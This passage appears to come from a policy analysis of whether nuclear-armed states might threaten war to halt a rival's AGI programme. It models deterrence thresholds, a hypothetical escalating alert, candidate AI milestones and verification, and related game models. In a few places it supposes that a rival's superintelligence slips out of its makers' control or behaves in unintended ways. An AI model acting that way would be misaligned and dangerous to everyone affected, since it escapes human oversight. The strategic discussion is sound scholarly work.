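V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With the same numbers, the threshold is again 262.5 if the strike has an 80 per cent chance of success. If the chance is only 10 per cent, the threshold rises to 9,100, which is how a secure second strike deters. The formula is the same as the one for worthwhile deployment when S is 0. The only difference between the two situations is that a state in the nuclear standoff can avoid the catastrophe by not attacking, whereas a state in Tan's AGI race may suffer it anyway because its rival has deployed.

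This result depends on the assumption that S is close to 0, meaning that the loser of the race gets almost nothing. Tan argues that AGI would dominate every field, including the military, so the loser would have no credible second strike. He does not explain how AGI would find the loser's submarines. Fearon's objections therefore apply to the assumption, and Tan cannot answer them with algebra.

The model also leaves out much of what the loser is supposed to lose. Tan describes the loser as losing its sovereignty, but his formulas include no penalty for that. If the winner's AGI behaves as intended and S is 0, the loser's payoff is 0, the same as for surviving in the nuclear standoff. If subjugation lowered the loser's payoff by a further X, and S stayed at 0, the threshold for racing would fall to I/π − X. With the numbers above, any X of more than 12.5 would make a state deploy even a worthless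 AGI to avoid coming second. The argument therefore depends heavily on X, which should be small for a state whose arsenal still protects it.

In Tan's race, states can only deploy or wait, so neither can sabotage the other or threaten it with war. If one could make the other's deployment carry a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear war with a loss of 1,000, the deploying state's threshold would double from 12.5 to 25. This danger would not cancel out when that state compared deploying with waiting, because waiting would avoid it. Brinkmanship could therefore restrain a state where the shared danger from AI does not, provided the state making the threat was willing to bear the same risk of war.

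### A danger that an arsenal cannot deter

A lagging state might also fear that its rival would lose control of a superintelligence. The threat of nuclear retaliation would not prevent this, because the rival's government would not have chosen to cause the harm and might be a victim itself. Even if Fearon is entirely right about second strikes, a lagging state could still have a lot to lose. If it saw a 5 per cent chance that the rival's project would end in a catastrophe as bad as a nuclear war, a loss of 1,000, this risk alone would add 50 to its expected loss, as much as the whole loss in the original example.

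The leading state would face the same danger, so if it agreed with this estimate, it should value its own programme less. Katzke and Futerman therefore treat the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 per cent chance that the other will too. If the lone racer got 9, that threshold would rise to 50 per cent.

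Tan is more pessimistic because he assumes the race is already under way and a state that holds back will see its rival deploy anyway. He also shows that fear of accidents can speed up a race, because a government that believes it is more careful than its rival has an extra reason to go first, and this reason grows with the size of the possible catastrophe. A lagging state is unlikely to win by going faster, so the same belief would give it a reason to stop its rival instead.

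### What leaders believe

Governments will act on their own estimates of these dangers, which may be wrong. Karl Mueller of RAND, an early critic of MAIM, argues in a collection by Kreps and colleagues that what decision-makers expect from AGI matters more for stability than how fast the technology advances. A leader who wrongly believed that a rival was about to neutralise his nuclear forces could be as dangerous as one who was right. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps thinks that the long period of uncertainty before AGI is the main danger, and that a faster and more open race might be safer.

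Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence, since it is by hypothesis beyond human conception. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is a good reason not to put the chance of losing second-strike capability at zero. However, it gives no estimate of that chance, and a government needs some estimate before it runs a nuclear risk.

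Even a small chance that its arsenal will fail can greatly increase the risk of war a lagging state should accept. Suppose that a state would lose 20 by coming second if its arsenal still worked, 500 by coming second if it did not, and 1,000 in a nuclear war. If the state is certain that its arsenal will survive, it should accept up to a 2 per cent chance of war to stop its rival, assuming that the rival would otherwise give way. If it sees a 10 per cent chance that its arsenal will fail, its expected loss from coming second is 68 and the limit rises to 6.8 per cent. At a 50 per cent chance of failure, the limit is 26 per cent, close to the lower end of Kennedy's estimate of the odds of war in 1962.

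A chance of adapting in time lowers the limit on the nuclear risk a state has reason to run. If the state that saw a 10 per cent danger also had an 80 per cent chance of noticing the problem and restoring its deterrent, its limit would fall from 6.8 per cent to about 3 per cent. Spending on quieter submarines or better decoys would thus reduce both the danger to the state and its limit.

The threat works only if the leading state shares, or at least knows, the lagging state's estimate of how much the lagging state stands to lose. A leading state that agrees with Fearon will expect the lagging state to accept little risk and may dismiss its warnings as bluff. The lagging state may meanwhile hold to its demand because it believes its survival is in danger. Each would then expect the other to back down, and Powell's models show that crises are most dangerous in that situation.

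### War, nuclear risk and catching up

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios in which fear of AGI might lead to preventive war. They judged the probability of war low in absolute terms, and found that a state was more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. Asked in effect whether the race makes war more likely, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) answered yes in *Import AI 430*, "if people believe in powerful AI". These views are compatible, because the race could make war more likely while the overall probability stays low.

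The finding about monopolies suggests that the danger of a leading state attacking a lagging one after AGI arrives may be greater than the danger of a lagging state attacking the leader beforehand. A government that already has AGI knows roughly what it would lose if others got it, while a government trying to stop AGI has only forecasts of its losses. The American nuclear monopoly after 1945 is a counterexample, because Washington did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to public opinion and to American leaders' reluctance to start another war.

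Preventive war is also a more drastic choice than brinkmanship. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think either might *risk* nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it saw the other's AI rapidly improving itself. Kennedy accepted a serious risk over Cuba mainly for political reasons, and a leader who feared for their country's independence might accept more.

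Mueller draws a similar warning from 1941, when Japan's leaders started a disastrous war because they thought their position was becoming hopeless. He notes that leaders compare an attack with what they expect to happen if they do nothing, and that Chinese leaders facing decisive defeat in the AI race might feel as Japan's did. A leading state can therefore reduce the danger by making second place more tolerable, for example by sharing technology or being more open about its projects.

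But a state in second place may not feel desperate. Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting American companies pay for the pioneering work while it concentrates on using the results better. It would then want to spy on American AI projects rather than destroy them. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. For such a government, the loss from coming second could be small, and nuclear threats would endanger the research it hoped to copy.

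Fast following works only if the follower can catch up before the leader's advantage becomes decisive. Progress might be too fast for that, or the leader might protect its models too well. China might also bet on the wrong technology. Delaney describes Chinese sceptics of current methods, and if they were wrong, China might be left working on different designs that made better use of its limited computing power.

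The leading state might also attack the follower to stop it from catching up, which Burdette and Demelash consider the more likely attack. A secure nuclear arsenal would help the follower here too, because the leader would be trying to compel a nuclear power to stop its research. The follower could respond to an attack on its laboratories by raising the risk of a war that the leader, with its new advantage, would have more reason to avoid.

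## Tying nuclear risk to an AI milestone

A lagging state that trusts its arsenal can wait until its rival makes a demand, but one that doubts its arsenal may want to act while the rival is still building its AI. If its conventional weapons cannot reach the rival's data centres and its hackers have achieved little, it may consider raising the risk of nuclear war until the rival stops.

### Whether any state has tried it

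Delaney, AI Frontiers and Mazarr all discuss possible attacks on a rival's AI projects, but none mentions a nuclear state that has raised an alert, held an exercise or made a nuclear threat because of a rival's AI progress. A state could have done so without public notice, since the mass media missed Nixon's 1969 alert for more than a decade. The Global Times commentary on striking Chinese data centres came close to a nuclear warning, but it was a newspaper's reply to a proposed attack, not to American progress in AI.

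Mazarr's account suggests that such threats may not have appeared yet because neither government expects a sudden defeat, so neither has much reason to run a nuclear risk to prevent one. He writes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. Most reports, he writes, describe Chinese experts as seeing a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

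The leaders of the United States and China agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons, according to RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025). The agreement does not address nuclear threats over a rival's AI progress. RAND calls the agreement modest but thinks the two countries could build on it to discuss restraint in developing advanced AI.

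### A constructed crisis

There is no known case to study, so this section uses a hypothetical one involving two nuclear-armed states. Private companies in the leading state train the world's best AI models. The lagging state has few AI data centres but many nuclear weapons on submarines and mobile launchers. Its leaders fear that superintelligence would allow the leading state to find and destroy those weapons. They demand that the leading state halt its AI programme, without saying for how long, and raise the risk of nuclear war in stages. All the probabilities that follow are assumptions.

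In the first four weeks, diplomats repeat the demand while missile crews hold a publicised exercise with dummy warheads. The risk of an unintended nuclear war is 0.05 per cent a week. During the next six weeks, the lagging state sends extra submarines to sea and fits real warheads to its mobile missiles. The leading state disperses its bombers, and the two navies start following each other's ships. The risk rises to 0.2 per cent a week. From the eleventh week, both states keep their whole nuclear forces on alert, and the risk rises to 0.5 per cent a week.

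Over the first ten weeks, the two states run a total risk of about 1.4 per cent. Starting low gives the leading state time to comply, as Schelling recommended, and lets the lagging state see whether milder pressure is enough.

An alert works only if the leading state's government decides to stop something, so the lagging state has to say what it wants stopped. It also has to be able to tell when the leading state has complied, or it will not know when to stand down.

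### Which milestone could serve as the trigger

A good trigger would be an event that the lagging state can see, that has clearly either happened or not, and that the leading state can halt in a way its rival can check. Kennedy's demand over Cuba came close to meeting these conditions. Several AI milestones are candidates, but each fails at least one of them.

A data centre's power supply is probably the easiest milestone to see. A site large enough to train a leading model needs electrical substations and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. But power increases gradually, and if the lagging state drew its line at one gigawatt per site, the leading state could stay under it by linking four sites of 300 megawatts each.

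Power also shows little about what the computers are doing, because a company can use the same building to train a model and to serve customers. Arnold, writing for AI Frontiers, imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. Officials could also underestimate a rival's progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 after using much less money and infrastructure than American companies did on leading models. Its developers partly credited better algorithms, which do not appear in satellite images.

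The lagging state could easily verify a halt if the leading state switched off a whole site. But that would also shut down services that ordinary businesses depend on, so it would be a much larger concession than stopping one project.

The start of a training run is a definite event, but outsiders cannot see it without spies. Developers also train a model in several phases, so a company could describe a forbidden run as further work on an old model. Checking that training had stopped would be at least as hard, because the company could keep serving customers from the same data centres and satellite images would probably show little change. Without spies or inspectors, the lagging state would have to rely on the company's own statements.

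A benchmark, a fixed test for AI models, doesn't draw an exact line even though it gives a number, because the score depends on how the testers run the test. Suppose a lagging state promises to raise its nuclear alert level when a rival's model reaches 90 per cent. If the model scores 60 per cent with the testers' own software and 95 per cent with its developer's software, the two governments can disagree about whether it has crossed the line.

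Scores also depend on the developer's cooperation. A company whose government faced a nuclear threat over a score could stop publishing scores. A halt in training would also not lower a score that a model had already reached.

The share of AI research done by AI systems is closer to what a lagging state would fear, because such research could turn a small lead into a large one. But only the companies can measure it. A rival would have to trust a company's judgement of what counts as work done by AI, and the company could change its definition under pressure. Even an honest company might publish its figure only after passing the rival's threshold. To verify a halt, the rival would have to find out whether people or programs were writing code and choosing experiments inside a private company.

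Military deployment is easier to see when it involves hardware, such as a network of submarine-hunting sensors or a large missile defence, than when it involves only software. The leading state can stop building the hardware, and its rival can check that it has stopped. Al Bayan's *خطأ خوارزمي قد يشعل حرباً* ("An algorithmic error may ignite a war") relays an analysis from *The National Interest*, an American magazine, of an intelligence report prepared with the help of AI. The report wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship before senior officials discovered the mistake. By this account, AI was already influencing military operations, so a demand that a rival never deploy military AI would have come too late. Such mistakes would also add to the autonomous risk during a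 nuclear alert.

A trigger based on military hardware would let the lagging state make a deterrent demand, such as "do not build the system that threatens our submarines." Demands of this kind have worked best between nuclear powers. But the trigger would not cover research, which the lagging state would want to stop if it believed that superintelligence could disarm it before it had time to respond.

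### False alarms and missed warnings

The milestones that outsiders can see most easily are therefore the least informative about the danger. A lagging state could track many indicators at once, including algorithms, energy, and the movements of researchers, as AI Frontiers recommends. Arnold doubts this would be enough. Progress may come in spurts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow. At least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, some at several sites. Governments also have reasons to use disinformation to understate their progress, and a rival may mistake spying on its AI projects for an attempt to steal the technology.

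Such monitoring could often mislead a state. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival has a dangerous project. The state's spies would raise the alarm 90 per cent of the time if the project existed, and 10 per cent of the time if it did not. After an alarm, the chance that the project exists is only 32 per cent. If the state would lose 50 units from a real project and nothing from an imaginary one, its expected loss after the alarm is 16 units. Its critical risk is then 1.6 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if it were sure the project existed.

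A frightened government might not make this adjustment. Arnold points out that if a missed warning could mean permanent domination, leaders may prefer to act on weak evidence. Each side may also expect the other to attack first. Kreps considers the long, uncertain period before AGI the main danger, and an alert over an ambiguous milestone would fall within it.

### Unclear red lines

Delaney lists the lack of clear red lines among the reasons China might not act against American AI. AI capability grows continuously, unlike a nuclear strike, which is a discrete event, and even the automation of AI research has no obvious starting point. The leading state could use salami tactics, adding computing power and enlarging its training runs so gradually that no single increase seemed worth a crisis. Western governments armed Ukraine in similarly small steps. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge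 from "a thousand incremental steps", at different times in different fields, so he sees no obvious threshold at which to attack.

But Delaney also replies that a state can deter without drawing a precise line. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew nobody would ever shoot. Similarly, the leading state might slow down because it does not know how far it can safely go.

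Delaney's example concerns deterrence. A Russian pilot can avoid trouble by staying away from the border, and an incident involves one aircraft. In the constructed crisis, the leading state's companies are already at work, and the lagging state wants them to stop. Ambiguity may make the leading state more cautious about its next step, but it leaves that state unsure how to end the alert. If engineers cancel one training run and the alert continues, the government may conclude that its rival will never be satisfied.

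Delaney also suggests that gradual escalation can show where the line is. In the constructed crisis, the lagging state could move from its exercise to real warheads the day after its rival announced a new model. This might work if the lagging state said why it was escalating. Otherwise the leading state would have to guess which of its actions had prompted the escalation, since it probably also released benchmark results and opened new data centres that month, and it might blame an unrelated dispute instead. Soviet officers had to guess what American alerts meant in 1969, with much less happening at the time.

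If the lagging state promised to do nothing below a certain threshold, the leading state could plan to stop just short of it and then cross it quickly. The lagging state might therefore prefer to keep the threshold vague, though this would leave the leading state unsure how to comply.

### The risk of an open-ended demand

If an alert carries a 0.5 per cent risk of nuclear war each week, the chance of avoiding war for 26 weeks is 0.995^26, or about 88 per cent. The cumulative risk is therefore about 12 per cent over 26 weeks and about 23 per cent over a year.

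In the original worked example, the target's critical risk was 1 per cent and the challenger's was 5 per cent. If risk accumulates at 0.5 per cent a week, the target reaches its limit after about two weeks and the challenger after about ten. A leading state in the target's position should therefore comply if it expects the alert to last more than two weeks.

An open-ended halt changes both limits. The leading state could lose its advantage for good, so complying is worse for it than under a six-month halt. If this makes halting worse by 90 units, continuing in peace is better than halting by 100 units instead of 10, and war is worse than halting by 900 instead of 990. The leading state's critical risk then rises to 100/1000, or 10 per cent.

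The lagging state will accept less risk, because it cannot be sure that a halt with no end date will last. The leading state might resume in secret, or under a new president. If the lagging state thinks there is an even chance of this, and if a broken halt would be as bad for it as no halt, its critical risk falls from 5 per cent to about 2.6 per cent. It can then justify an alert of about five weeks, while the leading state can justify enduring one for about 21 weeks. The change in the demand alone has given the leading state the advantage.

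With these values, neither state should knowingly accept the 12 per cent risk of a 26-week alert. A lagging state that was certain the alert would halt its rival's AI programme would accept the risk only if it expected to lose at least 122 units from the rival's AI, about an eighth of the loss from nuclear war. If it would lose 20 units with its arsenal intact and 500 without it, it would have to believe there was at least a 21 per cent chance that its arsenal would fail. If the halt had only an even chance of lasting, the expected loss from the rival's AI would have to be about 217 units, more than a fifth of the loss from nuclear war.

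States could still drift into such a long alert. After ten weeks without war, each government need only compare the danger still to come with what it hopes to gain. Suppose the lagging state always believes its rival will give way within the next five weeks. Each time it decides to continue, it accepts a further risk of about 2.5 per cent, which is within its limit. After about five such decisions, it will have run a total risk of 12 per cent, which it would have refused at the start.

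Compliance might not end the danger. If the lagging state keeps its forces on alert to enforce the halt, the leading state gets no relief from complying. If the lagging state stands down, it must be ready to renew the threat whenever it suspects cheating, as the United States had to do with Iraq in 1998. A demand for a halt of fixed length, with an agreed way to check it, would set the leading state back less and give both governments a date for ending the confrontation, but it would only delay the technology that the lagging state fears.

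### The temptation to finish sooner

The leading state might end the crisis by completing its project. Mazarr observes that a state which reaches superintelligence before a rival attacks could prevent the attack. If its superintelligence could also neutralise the rival's nuclear forces, the alert would no longer be a threat.

Suppose the leading state needs 26 weeks to finish at a normal pace, at a 12 per cent risk of war. If it could finish in 12 weeks by cutting safety tests, the risk would be 5.8 per cent, within its limit of 10 per cent. It should refuse to continue at the normal pace but be willing to sprint. To make a 12-week sprint too dangerous, the lagging state would have to raise the weekly risk to about 0.9 per cent. The lagging state would reach its own limit of 2.6 per cent in less than three weeks.

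A nuclear alert imposes a risk for each week that the project lasts, so it penalises slow, careful work more than haste. A threat against dangerous shortcuts would have the opposite effect, but outsiders would find it very hard to see whether a company was skipping tests.

States may have an incentive to rush even without a nuclear alert. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries choosing between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The model assumes that one of them will develop AGI and that the first to do so gets a larger payoff. When the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of accelerating, both countries tend to accelerate. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes pressure to launch an unfinished and unsafe AGI simply to prevent a rival from deploying first.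 A nuclear alert would add to that pressure by giving the leading state a deadline.

The argument for sprinting is weaker if superintelligence cannot disarm a nuclear state. The lagging state could then keep its nuclear forces on alert after the leading state finished the project, and the leading state would have taken extra safety risks without escaping the nuclear danger. But a lagging state that believed its arsenal would survive would have had less reason to start the crisis.

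The leading state could also hide its work. Delaney notes that if Washington expected attacks that would force it to back down, its best strategy might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly. An alert that drove research into secret sites would make it even harder for the lagging state to tell whether the leader had met its demand.

### Private companies and proof of a halt

Khrushchev could order his own ships to turn round, but private companies do most AI research. According to the *National Interest* analysis, they developed more than 90 per cent of the most notable AI models in 2025, which makes national capabilities hard to measure. A president who wanted to comply would need legal power over several companies, some with laboratories abroad, and a way to know what each was doing. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments can direct this work. Delaney assumes something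 similar, reasoning that Washington would probably take more control once a rival started to attack American AI.

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* finds that a state cannot prove to a rival that it is complying with mutual restraint, even if it wants to, when its AI industry is not transparent to its own government. In the paper's model, each of two states first chooses how closely to supervise its AI industry. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, they can comply, race openly or cheat in secret. The paper recommends registers of computing power, licences, inspections of data centres and compulsory reporting of incidents. Governments would need to create these before a crisis, because a state could hardly build an inspection system in ten weeks while both sides' missiles were on alert.

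Private companies may also make it easier for a leader to give way without admitting it. Delaney suggests that the United States could attribute a slowdown to its own safety concerns. Kennedy's secrecy about the missiles in Turkey similarly helped him avoid appearing to yield. But the lagging state could not tell a concession from a company's temporary pause, and might stand down shortly before the company resumed.

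The leading state would also need some assurance that its rival would not use a halt to overtake it. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI too, but each side would still have to verify the other's restraint. RAND's model suggests that mutual restraint depends on whichever state has more to lose from transparency, and that the threat of punishment for cheating weakens as AGI seems nearer, because less time is left to punish. RAND therefore recommends that governments agree early on arrangements that link a state's conduct before AGI to what it receives afterwards. A lagging state could offer inspections of its own laboratories or promise to end the alert on a fixed schedule. But a nuclear alert would make the lagging state's promises harder to believe, and the leading state might reasonably worry that its rival would use the same threat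 to demand something else.

### What simulations and game models add

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game in which one side might attack the other's AI industry to secure a lead or to prevent the other from achieving AGI first. Its designers want to learn when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force, how players' beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND presents the lessons of the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, so they cannot yet be used to estimate how likely a government would be to attack. The question about beliefs matters most to the constructed crisis, because the outcome could reverse if the lagging state expected to lose more or less, even if the weekly risk stayed the same.

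*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, published by Faster, Please!, summarises another set of RAND exercises, Cyber Surprise, which has produced more definite findings. In six sessions in 2025, analysts and former officials played the cabinet-level committee that advises an American president in emergencies. In the scenario, they learned that China had an AI system that was rapidly repairing the weaknesses American spies had used to enter Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit the American economy and Taiwan, and the players could not establish whether China, an out-of-control AI system or somebody else was responsible.

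Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use their remaining access before they lost it, although they felt they knew too little about the system, and even about how far comparable American models had progressed. This suggests that leaders might respond to an ambiguous milestone by acting early on poor evidence. It does not suggest that they would do so by raising the risk of nuclear war, because the players represented the United States, which has many ways to strike China, and they faced no nuclear alert or real danger.

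Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games between the United States and China. The first is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would do better if they both cooperated. For illustration, suppose each state gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage each other. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each state then does better by sabotaging, whether its rival cooperates (4 instead of 3) or sabotages (1 instead of 0). Root similarly finds that mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but that the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

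He then adds repeated play, the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that might come from an AGI breakthrough. Each makes the competition less stable. In many other games, repeated play helps players cooperate because they face the prospect of future punishment. One possible explanation for the difference, from RAND's work on mutual restraint, is that punishment deters less as players come to expect the game to end early.

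Root's final version includes dangers that accumulate over time and threaten both states, such as misuse of AI or systems that do not behave as their makers intended. These could create conditions for cooperation. A nuclear alert also creates cumulative risk for both states, but the state that raised it can end it, so its rival may wait for it to lose its nerve instead of negotiating. Neither state can end the danger from AI on its own if the other continues, so both have a reason to negotiate. Root's result therefore gives more support to an agreement based on a shared fear of AI than to one that a lagging state tries to force with its nuclear weapons.

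### The historical cases and the constructed crisis

On the conditions that mattered in the historical cases, the hypothetical crisis looks more like Nixon's 1969 alert and Russia's attempts to stop arms deliveries than like the cases in which the other side did what the threatener wanted.

| Case and result | Discrete demand | Visible compliance | Deterrence or compellence | Balance of stakes | Duration |
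|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962: Soviet missiles withdrawn | Yes, remove the missiles | Yes for the missiles, no for the warheads | Compellence | Serious for both leaders, but Khrushchev could give way and still protect Cuba | Six days from Kennedy's speech to Khrushchev's agreement |
| American alert, 1969: no concession | No, the alert did not state its purpose | Poor, since Moscow would have pressed Hanoi in private | Compellence, through a third party | Moscow was the target, but Hanoi had more at stake | Seventeen days |
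| American alert, 1973: no Soviet troops sent, though perhaps none would have gone | Yes, do not send troops | Yes | Deterrence | Moscow lost little by holding back | Days |
| Russia and NATO forces, from 2022: NATO stayed out of the fighting | Yes, do not fight Russia in Ukraine | Yes | Deterrence | Higher for Russia, since Ukraine was not a NATO member | Years |
| Russia and arms for Ukraine, from 2022: some deliveries delayed, few prevented | No, the weapons came in many small steps | Mostly, since governments announced many deliveries | Deterrence of new weapons, compellence over existing supplies | High for Russia overall, but low for each delivery | Years |
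| Constructed AI crisis: no historical result | Only if the lagging state picks a narrow trigger, which may miss the danger | Good for power and military hardware, poor for training and research without inspections | Compellence | Possibly very high for both, and each may doubt the other's estimate | Open-ended, with a 12 per cent risk of war over 26 weeks at 0.5 per cent a week |
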